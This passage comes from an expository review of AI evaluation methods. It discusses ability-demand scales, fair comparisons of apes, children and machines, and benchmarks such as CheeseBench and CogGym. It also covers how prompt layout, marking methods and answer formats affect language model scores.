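The layout did not detect the "fraudsters", agents that used tricks such as going to the last place they had seen the reward. It had no term for such strategies, so their successes counted as evidence of object permanence. It also produced a false negative because it didn't include the type of each task. One imaginary agent understood hidden objects reliably only when they were under cups. Without the task type, the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and also had trouble with platforms, which appeared in all the other object-permanence tasks.

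The typical error in object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout and 0.28 for all 30 agents. The lower error is encouraging if the evaluator has thought of everything that matters. With real agents, the evaluator usually can't tell whether they have, and must look for cases where the predictions are wrong.

### Rating every question on the same scales

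An expert has to build a separate measurement layout for each set of tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the approach more general in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating what a question requires, on scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. A puzzle about someone's false belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale means that about a tenth as many people could answer the question.

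The other two scales, and a separate rating of how hard a question is to guess, cover auxiliary features. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model might have memorised it. *Volume* reflects how long the question takes. If a question contains ten easy sums and earns a mark only when all ten are right, the arithmetic is no harder than in a single sum, but someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time will earn the mark only about 60% of the time. *Unguessability* is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for an ordinary question with four options.

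GPT-4o rated how much each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks demands of different abilities. To estimate one of a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level of demand for that ability, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a curve, and the estimate is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If the hardest of those questions made up a much larger part of the test, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the estimate would still be 4.3.

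This estimate doesn't use results from other models. In methods that infer abilities from a whole group of models, adding new models can change the scores of old ones, which is inconvenient when new models appear every month.

In the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use the profiles to explain some puzzling scores. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the harder of two sets of olympiad problems. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, well above the demands of GSM8K but close to those of the olympiad problems. It did slightly worse on GPQA, a science test, than on the easier olympiad set (59.1% against 61.8%), although GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge, so treating it as a pure reasoning test would underrate the model's reasoning.

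None of the 20 benchmarks measured what its designers claimed without also making substantial other demands. One test of medical calculation, for instance, depended on finding the relevant details in the patient's notes.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly. They measured its accuracy as the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The table compares the program with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the question's text.

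| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | about 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | much lower than on familiar tasks |

The ratings are most useful on unfamiliar questions, which is where evaluators need help. Even so, 0.75 leaves many individual successes and failures unexplained.

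The method depends on accurate ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86. A much smaller language model scored 0.74, and its ratings gave worse predictions. But the people who wrote the instructions and a model following them could all make the same mistake. For instance, they might all attribute a word problem's difficulty to the arithmetic when it actually comes from the layout.

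Accurate prediction also doesn't prove that the scales measure the abilities they are named after. Hard questions tend to be demanding in several ways at once, and two pairs of scales had correlations above 0.8. A rating for "logical reasoning" could therefore predict failure partly because it tracks some other difficulty. A stricter test would rewrite questions to reduce only one demand, then check whether the models with low scores on that ability are the ones that improve. Zhou and colleagues describe how their profiles could be used to predict the effects of such changes, but their accuracy figures come from predicting answers to existing questions.

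## Giving different kinds of test-taker comparable conditions

Schools often have to reduce one demand of a test for a particular student. A student who can barely see will fail a printed history exam however much history she knows, so the school has someone read the questions to her. NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025), a set of slides from an American measurement council, also gives the example of a law graduate with poor motor control after a brain injury, who takes the bar exam on a laptop. Testers call such changes *accommodations*, which also include extra time, rest breaks and large print.

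Identical conditions would make the exam harder for these two people than for everyone else. But changing the conditions for them may change what the exam measures, in which case their marks would no longer mean the same as other people's. Sireci, in *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, calls an accommodated standardised test "the ultimate psychometric oxymoron". Researchers who compare apes with children, or people with language models, face the same dilemma, but their test-takers differ much more.

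### Who gains from the change

Suppose Ana's teacher lets the class write their algebra answers by hand. If typing was the only problem, the slow typists' marks should rise and the fast typists' marks should stay where they were. Psychometricians call this prediction the *interaction hypothesis*: an accommodation should help the students with the impairment and nobody else. A weaker standard, *differential boost*, requires only that it help them more. Checking either one takes four averages, because both groups have to take the test both ways. Here are some invented scores:

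| | Ordinary time | Extra time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a disability | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Other students | 70 | 74 | 4 |

Extra time fails the interaction test here because the students without a disability also gained 4 points. It passes the differential-boost test because the students with a disability gained more, 12 points. The other students' gain suggests that the time limit was lowering their scores too. If the school gives extra time only to the students with a disability, it will compare 62 with 70, a gap of 8 points, when the gap with extra time for both groups is 12. If the exam isn't meant to measure speed, the simplest solution is to give everyone longer.

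The committee behind the National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004) commissioned Sireci and colleagues to review the evidence on test accommodations. Their review, *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, found that few conclusions held across studies because the accommodations and the students varied so much. The most consistent finding was that extra time helped students with disabilities more than it helped others, which led Sireci and colleagues to propose revising the interaction hypothesis.

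A differential boost doesn't prove that an accommodation is fair. If the other students already score 97%, they have almost no room to improve, so the boost may only reflect the ceiling. Help that supplies the ability being tested will also benefit the weakest students most. A calculator, for example, would produce a large differential boost on a test of mental arithmetic.

Buzick and Stone (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation*, found that reading a test aloud raised the scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.56 standard deviations in reading and by less in mathematics. Reading a mathematics test aloud removes a demand that is separate from mathematical ability. The gain may be larger on reading tests because the person reading aloud does some of the reading that the test is meant to measure.

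Samuels (2010), in *Special Education Report Roundup*, describes a study in which Jennifer Randall and George Engelhard gave accommodations to students with and without disabilities. Their results suggested that having a reading test read aloud may be a valid accommodation for younger students with disabilities but may give older ones an unfair advantage.

Whether help with decoding print is legitimate depends on what "reading" means. Decoding is arguably an auxiliary demand if the test is about understanding a passage, but it is part of the ability if the test is about getting meaning from print. According to a National Assessment Governing Board summary of Sireci's advice, schools may offer the accommodation but should not combine the resulting scores with ordinary ones. The advice is less strict about extra time, as long as the test isn't supposed to measure reading speed.

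### Apes in cages

Researchers who compare species often can't give both groups both versions of a test, as a school can with its students, and many have not matched even the conditions they could control. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) examines nine studies that compared apes directly with children and credited the children with better social understanding. In all nine, the researchers tested the apes in cages and the children outside them. The children had grown up with people who pointed at things and handed things over, while most of the apes had not. The researchers had recruited the children mainly through advertisements and used whatever captive apes were available.

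The groups also differed in age. In one study the children were 12 months old and the apes were 19 years old on average. The species' ages overlapped in only one of the nine studies. With so many differences, nobody can tell from the scores whether evolution or something else produced the gap.

A single detail, such as the distance to an object, can matter a lot in these comparisons. In one of the nine studies, researchers placed toys less than two metres from children and food six metres from apes, out of reach in both cases. About half of the children pointed from where they were. None of the ten apes gestured until it had gone as close to the food as it could. The researchers concluded that only humans assume the kind of shared understanding that makes pointing from a distance worthwhile. Leavens and others then offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the children's distance, and about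 half signalled without moving closer.

Upbringing may matter as much as distance. In a 1997 experiment, children were better than apes at using a person's pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But two of the eight apes, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, had grown up among people and did about as well as the children. Two animals are weak evidence, especially when a critic picks them out afterwards. Still, they were the only apes whose preparation was anything like the children's, and averaging the scores of all eight apes obscured their result.

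### Dogs behind the same barrier

Researchers can test the effect of a cage by putting other animals behind one. In most earlier pointing studies, chimpanzees had sat behind a barrier while dogs moved freely. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* (2012), Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues tested 20 chimpanzees and 32 dogs, half of the dogs with a barrier between them and the experimenter. She pointed to one of two objects behind the animal and rewarded the animal for bringing her that object. An animal choosing at random would be right in 8 of 16 trials on average.

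Dogs averaged 12.2 correct without the barrier and 10.1 with it, while the chimpanzees averaged 8.2. Giving the dogs the same barrier as the chimpanzees removed about half of the difference between the species, and the remaining half was statistically reliable. The chimpanzees handed over an object on 96% of trials, so they understood that part of the task and were willing to do it.

The dogs were still pets, and the chimpanzees lived in a zoo or a sanctuary. Kirchhofer and colleagues found no reliable difference between hand-reared chimpanzees and those raised by their mothers, but neither group had lived like a family dog. *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing*, a reply to the study, lists apes with closer human contact that understood requests made by pointing. Gua, an infant chimpanzee, would close a door or fetch an object when someone pointed and told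 her to.

A later experiment included four of the same chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) hid tools in one of two boxes and gave nine chimpanzees a key that would open only one. The chimpanzees chose correctly 73% of the time when the experimenter pointed, called the chimpanzee's name and imitated the grunts chimpanzees make over food. They chose correctly 53% of the time with silent pointing, and 46% of the time with grunts and a gaze but no pointing. Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can use a helpful point but pay little attention to people while looking for food.

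This is good evidence that the earlier failures don't show an inability to follow pointing, but weaker evidence that inattention caused them. Kirchhofer's experimenter also spoke, telling the animals "Give it to me!" while she pointed. One of the four returning chimpanzees, Indi, was right on 11 of 12 trials even with silent pointing, although no chimpanzee in the 2012 study had beaten chance. Indi may have learned about pointing in the meantime, or may have found fetching tools for a meal more worthwhile than fetching a sponge for a stranger.

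### What a control condition can answer

Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)*, objected that most claims of human uniqueness rest on comparing white, middle-class Westerners with captive chimpanzees. Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied that experiments already control for most differences in procedure. They also knew of no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, or that Western middle-class children differ from other very young children in basic abilities.

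Critics point out that apes are tested by a human, whereas children are tested by their own species. Tomasello (2018), in *Great Apes and Human Development*, explains how controls address this objection. The same apes that fail a false-belief test can pass a similar test about whether someone knows something, with the same experimenter and procedure. So neither the experimenter's species nor being tested in a cage can by itself explain why they fail one test and pass the other.

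The argument is sound for any demand that affects both tests equally. It is weaker when a demand matters only in the harder test, as the stick did for apes still learning the maze. It also supports a comparison with children less well than it supports the conclusion that apes find one problem harder than another, because an ape raised like the children might also have passed the false-belief test.

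Tomasello reports that for years apes mostly failed tests of whether they understood what others see and know. Almost all of these tests required an ape to cooperate with a human, usually by understanding some form of communication. The early experiments missed this obstacle, which a control condition can't reveal if every version of the test includes it. When Brian Hare designed experiments in which chimpanzees competed with one another for food, subordinate animals could tell whether a dominant rival had seen the food.

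Tomasello notes that gorillas and bonobos systematically use tools in captivity but not in the wild, so captive animals may show more skill than wild ones. Tomasello and Call also cite evidence that apes raised by humans have more cognitive skills than wild apes. This evidence counters Boesch's view but supports the argument by Leavens and colleagues that upbringing affects the scores. The evidence on children is firmer. A study of three very different cultures found that skills such as pointing and imitation appeared at nearly the same ages in all three.

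### Fair tests for machines

Firestone borrowed the idea of a "species-fair" comparison from this kind of research and made three proposals for comparing people with machines. His examples come from image recognition.

Evaluators can give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. The classifier receives the exact pixels, while people see them through a screen and their eyes, so this mistake doesn't by itself show a profound difference between human and machine vision. Some of the changes are too small to alter what an ordinary screen displays. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make these classifiers call a cat a dog, they had to add features that looked doglike to people too,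 and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

Evaluators can also impose a machine's limitation on people. Classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would call the same pattern a lot of black and white bars, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same list, people matched the machine's choices more often than chance. This suggests that some of the machine's strangest answers came from the answer format, though it doesn't mean that people saw a crossword.

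Firestone's remaining proposal is to give people and machines different materials. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Classifiers' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, which suggested that they recognised objects in a fundamentally different way, but the researchers had found those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues found patches by testing a classifier instead, its accuracy dropped just as sharply as people's had.

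This last proposal needs the most care, because an evaluator who can choose separate materials for people and machines can keep choosing until the results match. Funke and colleagues avoided this by using the same procedure to select both sets. People and machines still needed different patches, so the result shows that they fail in a similar pattern, not that they see in the same way.

Firestone also describes a difference that remained under comparable conditions. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and networks had the same two possible answers, and reducing the networks' visual acuity would hardly have helped them. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, at least for the networks of that time.

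### When only one side gets practice

Instructions and practice can also make a comparison unfair. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The test covered agreement between a subject and its verb ("keys … are") when other nouns came between them. People did better than the models on the difficult sentences.

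Millière and Rathkopf describe how Andrew Lampinen re-examined the comparison between people and models in 2023. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

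The examples probably showed the models what the task was rather than teaching them the grammar, since a few sentences are unlikely to teach a general rule, and the people had practised too. But there is no exact way to equate a training session for a person with three or four lines of text for a model. Lampinen's result therefore overturns the original claim that people were better, but doesn't establish how much better or worse the models would be with equal preparation.

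### One experiment, two versions

Many comparisons now require translating the whole test into another format. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), for example, 50 people played a graphical game while language models played an equivalent text version with the same instructions. If one group does worse at part of such a game, the difference in display might be responsible. Giving some people the text version would help to check this.

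*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produced the human and model versions of each experiment from a single source. It converted each of 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a standard computer-readable description of the instructions, materials and questions. Software then turned each description into a web page for people or a prompt for a model. An AI agent drafted the descriptions, and a researcher compared each one with the original experiment and sent it back for correction until the two matched.

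CogGym measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not how well it performs. Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer. The measure is R², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's. An R² of 1 means the model's averages perfectly predict people's.

| Material | Best of 50 models | One half of the people against the other half |
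|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Faulty conversion could have caused these gaps, so Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new people to take 15 of the converted experiments. Their answers matched the original participants' with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversion therefore kept most of what affected people's answers. But the new participants used the web page, so this check can't detect anything lost between the description and the model's prompt.

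The low score for video could come from poor perception, the length of the input, or trouble reasoning about moving scenes. The table can't separate these causes because the video and text experiments were different. Showing models the same experiment as a video and as a written description would be more informative.

One of CogGym's measures also gives people and models different tasks. Wu and colleagues wanted to compare the spread of answers as well as the average, but a model asked the same question repeatedly gives nearly the same answer each time. So they asked the models to state how answers would be distributed across the options, while people had just answered the question. The project leaves out response times and any task in which the participant's last response affects what happens next.

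### Rat mazes made of text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) translates tests between much more distant subjects. It turns nine laboratory tasks for rats and mice into grids of text characters, which a language model explores by moving forward, turning or staying put. As in the laboratory, nobody tells the subject what the goal is. Every task has the same prompt, which contains only an instruction to maximise reward and some general advice. The table describes four of the tasks.

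| Rodent task | What the text version keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Water maze: find a platform hidden under the surface | Landmarks and several starting points | Swimming becomes steps on a grid, and a symbol marks the platform |
| Radial arm maze: collect food from four of eight arms | The need to remember which arms it has visited | There are no smells to follow |
| Shuttle box: change compartments before a shock | A signal that comes before the punishment | The sound becomes text and the shock becomes a negative reward |
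| Lever box: press the correct lever for food | The levers and the link to a reward | Food becomes a number, and the subject isn't hungry |

The water maze loses the most when it is converted to a grid. A rat can't see the platform, so it has to remember the platform's position relative to the landmarks. Bugaud lists the hidden goal among the features he preserved, but acknowledges that the platform appears on the grid as a visible symbol. A simple route-finding program that looks for the symbol succeeds every time. A language model trained on similar grids might infer what the symbol means and move to it without using any spatial memory.

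Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with an average success rate of 86.7%, compared with an estimated 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. No rodent took this version of the test. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, which use other measures of success, and he describes them as order-of-magnitude reference points. They represent animals at the end of several training sessions, whereas each model had a single run. The figures also depend on which animals are used. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, and sedentary rats reached only about 53%.

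The scoring also favours the models. Each model played every task in three views: an overhead map, a cropped map centred on its position, and a rough first-person picture made of text characters. Bugaud counted only the model's best view for each task. Counting only the overhead map lowers the models' averages by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could erase Opus 4.7's lead of about 8 points over the rodents.

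Small changes to the interface had even larger effects. One open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, succeeded 20% of the time when it had to choose 16 moves at once and 57% when its prompt included only the most recent observation instead of the last five. Each figure comes from 135 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Bugaud therefore describes CheeseBench as a test of a model together with its interface.

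Some of the results are still evidence about the models themselves. In the radial arm maze, Opus 4.7 succeeded on every trial and no open model succeeded on more than 10%, so the text format doesn't make the task impossible, although it may make it harder for weaker models. The order was reversed in the shuttle box, where a larger open Qwen model avoided the punishment 95% of the time and most of the leading commercial models managed only 10–40%. Bugaud suggests that the commercial models were more cautious about acting while the rewards were unclear, and ran out of steps. A longer trial would show whether they couldn't learn to avoid the punishment or were just slow to try.

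## Question and answer formats in tests of language models

Small differences in how a prompt is laid out can greatly change a language model's score, though they ought not to matter. Examples include whether the prompt says "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", and whether a line break or a pair of vertical bars separates the passage from the answer. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested models such as Llama 2 on 53 tasks, using ten equivalent layouts for each task that differed only in capitals, spacing, punctuation and the way options were numbered. The median gap between a model's best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 76 points.

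Scores still depended on layout when models were larger, were given extra worked examples or had been trained to follow instructions. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so an evaluator couldn't choose one good layout for all models. When either of two sizes of Llama 2 led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different one. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores instead of a single number.

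### How much of the swing came from the marking

Most of those scores came from comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the permitted answers, so the model never had to write an answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that rigid scoring of this kind produces much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, phrasing the prompts for each benchmark in 12 ways. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they first took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Then they let the model write a reply, and a second language model, given the correct answer, judged whether the reply matched it.

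The change of marking had a large effect on scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When Hua and colleagues marked answers by probability, the model Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt. When they used the model grader, Gemma 2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

The table shows how well the models' rankings under one prompt matched their rankings under another, where 1 means the order never changed. "Rigid" marking means probability scoring for the first three benchmarks and a rule-based program for MATH. For the last column, human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

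| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid marking | Rank correlation, model grader | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The program that grades MATH answers simplifies algebra and recognises equivalent expressions, and it gave rankings as stable as the model grader's. A grader therefore doesn't have to be a language model, but it must recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. The program that rejected 1/2 because its stored answer was 0.5 failed to do this.

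The prompt still mattered under better marking. On the science test GPQA Diamond, rewording it changed the verdict at least once on nearly half of the questions. The average hardly moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The rankings on that benchmark also remained unstable. The correlation of 0.50 in the table covers four open models, and it reaches 0.90 only when three proprietary models are added.

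The two methods differ in how they mark answers, but one also lets the model reply in its own words, which may account for some of the improvement. Hua and colleagues showed that scoring can create large swings, but they tested newer models than Sclar and colleagues did, so they have not shown that scoring created all of the swings seen in 2023.

### Describing the picture before solving the puzzle

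When a puzzle is presented in pictures, a model may fail because it can't make out what they show. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is unrelated to ARC-Challenge, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People often treat a low score on ARC as evidence of poor reasoning.

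Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, split the task into two stages. A model first described each image without seeing the others, so that the descriptions couldn't contain hints about the rule. It then tried to solve the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC puzzles, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver decides whether a drawing fits a concept. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, improved from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE, which asks which objects make a panel light up.

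The group also read the models' reasoning to find out where each failure began. These are the results for GPT-4o on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles:

| Outcome | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoning error | 5 | 13 |
| Solved | 6 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues attributed each of GPT-4o's failures to the earliest step that went wrong, so they did not count reasoning errors on puzzles that the model had misperceived. With images only, they attributed 39 of the 44 failures to perception. With descriptions, the model made 15 fewer perception errors but solved only seven more puzzles, because it made eight more reasoning errors. Among the puzzles with no recorded perception error, it solved 6 of 11 without descriptions and 13 of 26 with them, or about half each time. GPT-4o would therefore still have failed some puzzles if it had perceived them all correctly.

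LLaVA-1.5's errors on ACRE came more clearly from how it perceived the images. Its success rate rose from 34.5% with its own image descriptions to 82.5% with GPT-4o's, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o achieved alone from the images.

Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that any gain from a model's own descriptions must come from better perception, on the grounds that the inductive problem is no easier. They prompted the model to look for objects, colours and shapes, and deciding to treat a patch of cells as an object may be part of the reasoning the puzzle is meant to test. Descriptions that only listed the colour of every cell would have helped to separate perception from reasoning. Both models were also well behind the best of their time, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

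### Correct grids and unintended rules

Evaluators usually give the model each ARC grid as a matrix of digits, with one digit for each colour, so most published results don't involve pictures. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared digits with images on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside". It also varied the models' reasoning effort and whether they could run Python code. The table gives the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

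| Model | Digits | Digits with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

People who saw the images got 73% right. Going by accuracy alone, o3 was slightly better than people at abstract reasoning when the puzzles were made of digits and very poor at it when they were made of pictures. Raising o3's effort from low to medium added nine points with digits and nothing with images. Python made little difference with digits but a large one with images, probably because the model could use image-processing software. Without Python, the models often misjudged even the size of the grid.

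Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer, and sorted the rules into three groups: the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fitted the examples, and a rule that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Working from digits, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the numerical value of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples only because it treated the digits as numbers, when the designers had meant them as arbitrary labels, and it produced the wrong grid for the test.

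With digits and Python, o3 produced the correct grid on 75.6% of the puzzles, but about 27% of those grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. It therefore combined a correct grid with the intended rule on at most 55% of the puzzles. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid on only 29.2%. The gap was wider for Gemini, which stated the intended rule on 23.5% and produced the correct grid on 5.8%. Accuracy thus overstated the models' ability to find the intended ideas when the puzzles used digits and understated it when they used images.

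The models may have failed some of the image tasks because they wrote the answer incorrectly after finding the rule. They had to answer in digits in both formats, so with images they also had to translate colours and positions into a matrix.

Only about 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but for about another 19% the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. People never saw the digits, so they could not sort colours by number. Beger and colleagues concede that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from digits. Testing people with digits, or replacing the models' digits with symbols that have no natural order, would show how much these shortcuts depend on the format.

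A model could also make up its stated rule to fit its answer. The grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, which is reassuring but doesn't exclude that possibility. When they ran each model three times on 48 test cases, the overall percentages stayed about the same, but the rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54–56% of eligible cases. The rules are therefore better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solved a particular puzzle.

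### Answering from the options alone

With multiple choice, the marker doesn't have to recognise unusual wordings, but the options can give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and tested it on items it had not trained on.

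| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% |

Two of these benchmarks were attempts to fix this problem. TruthfulQA went from four options to two after other researchers showed that the odd one out was often correct. GoldenSwag is a selection of questions from the older HellaSwag benchmark that had been harder for models to answer from the options alone. After training, the small model scored 87% on HellaSwag and higher on GoldenSwag.

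Adding more options didn't help either. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which lowers the accuracy expected from random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the model's accuracy stayed at about 40%. A language model wrote the extra wrong answers, and they may have features that reveal they are wrong.

Like the tests that withheld an image or a premise, these results show that shortcuts exist, but not that every model uses them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options alone.

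Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching* as an alternative. The model sees the question without options and writes an answer, and another language model compares it with the correct one. Hua and colleagues' grader worked the same way. Chandak and colleagues compared the accuracy of different marking methods on difficult problems from MATH, where a program can check written answers reliably. The table shows how closely each method's marks agreed with the program's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

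| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Grading by a much larger model without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model's most probable option, with no options shown | 0.07 |

Giving the grader the correct answer matters more than the grader's size. The same large model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.98 when it could compare each answer with the correct one.

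Judging options separately put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model got right. Similar averages are therefore not enough to show that the methods are interchangeable.

People had to grade the ordinary-language answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. When recent models graded the same answers, they agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. This result covers only questions that have one correct answer and make sense without their options. More than half of the original questions were excluded for this reason, and the remaining set had a larger share of science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

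Removing the options lowered scores on the suitable GPQA Diamond questions by more than 20 points, and the best model got 60%. It also changed the rankings on both benchmarks. Some commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, while several open models moved down. The free-response ranking is more useful for choosing a chatbot, since people seldom give a chatbot four possible answers. Multiple choice can still be a fair test of whether a model recognises a correct answer.

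### One question, two verdicts

Other studies have compared the formats on the same questions, but their findings about what changes are less consistent. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) gave seven AI systems six real medical cases in both formats, with the same patient and images each time. The table shows how many systems passed.

| Case | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
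| Degenerative neck condition | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Failed knee fixation | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Hip fracture with another illness | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Childhood deformity on both sides | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, 16 differed. In ten, the system passed only in free response, and in six it passed only in multiple choice. The graders' notes suggest a reason for each kind of difference. A system could pass in free response by mentioning every reasonable treatment, but in multiple choice it had to choose one. On the case with several leg injuries, most systems missed a fracture or failed to reach a diagnosis when they had to write their own answer, and the list of options seems to have helped some of them find the right one.

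Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format effect is real because the confidence interval for the proportion of changed verdicts, 25–53%, excludes zero. But that proportion could be above zero without any format effect, because a system can change its verdict when it gets the same question in the same format twice, as the researchers noticed on different dates. Suppose format made no difference and every verdict were an independent draw with a 24% chance of a pass, the average across both formats. Two verdicts would then differ 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or 36%, of the time, which is about 15 pairs in 42. Real systems are probably more consistent than that. Since each system answered each version only once, it is impossible to tell how many of the 16 observed changes came from format.

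The neck case is harder to attribute to chance, because six systems changed in the same direction. But the marking may have played a part, since a system needed sound working as well as the correct option to pass in multiple choice. On another case, all seven systems chose the correct option, but three failed because they had misread the image.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used far more questions in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* and found a simpler pattern. They asked six chatbots about the day's BBC stories, with five options per question and then with none, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without. Three language models graded the free responses, and all three agreed on 805 of them. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever grader the researchers used.

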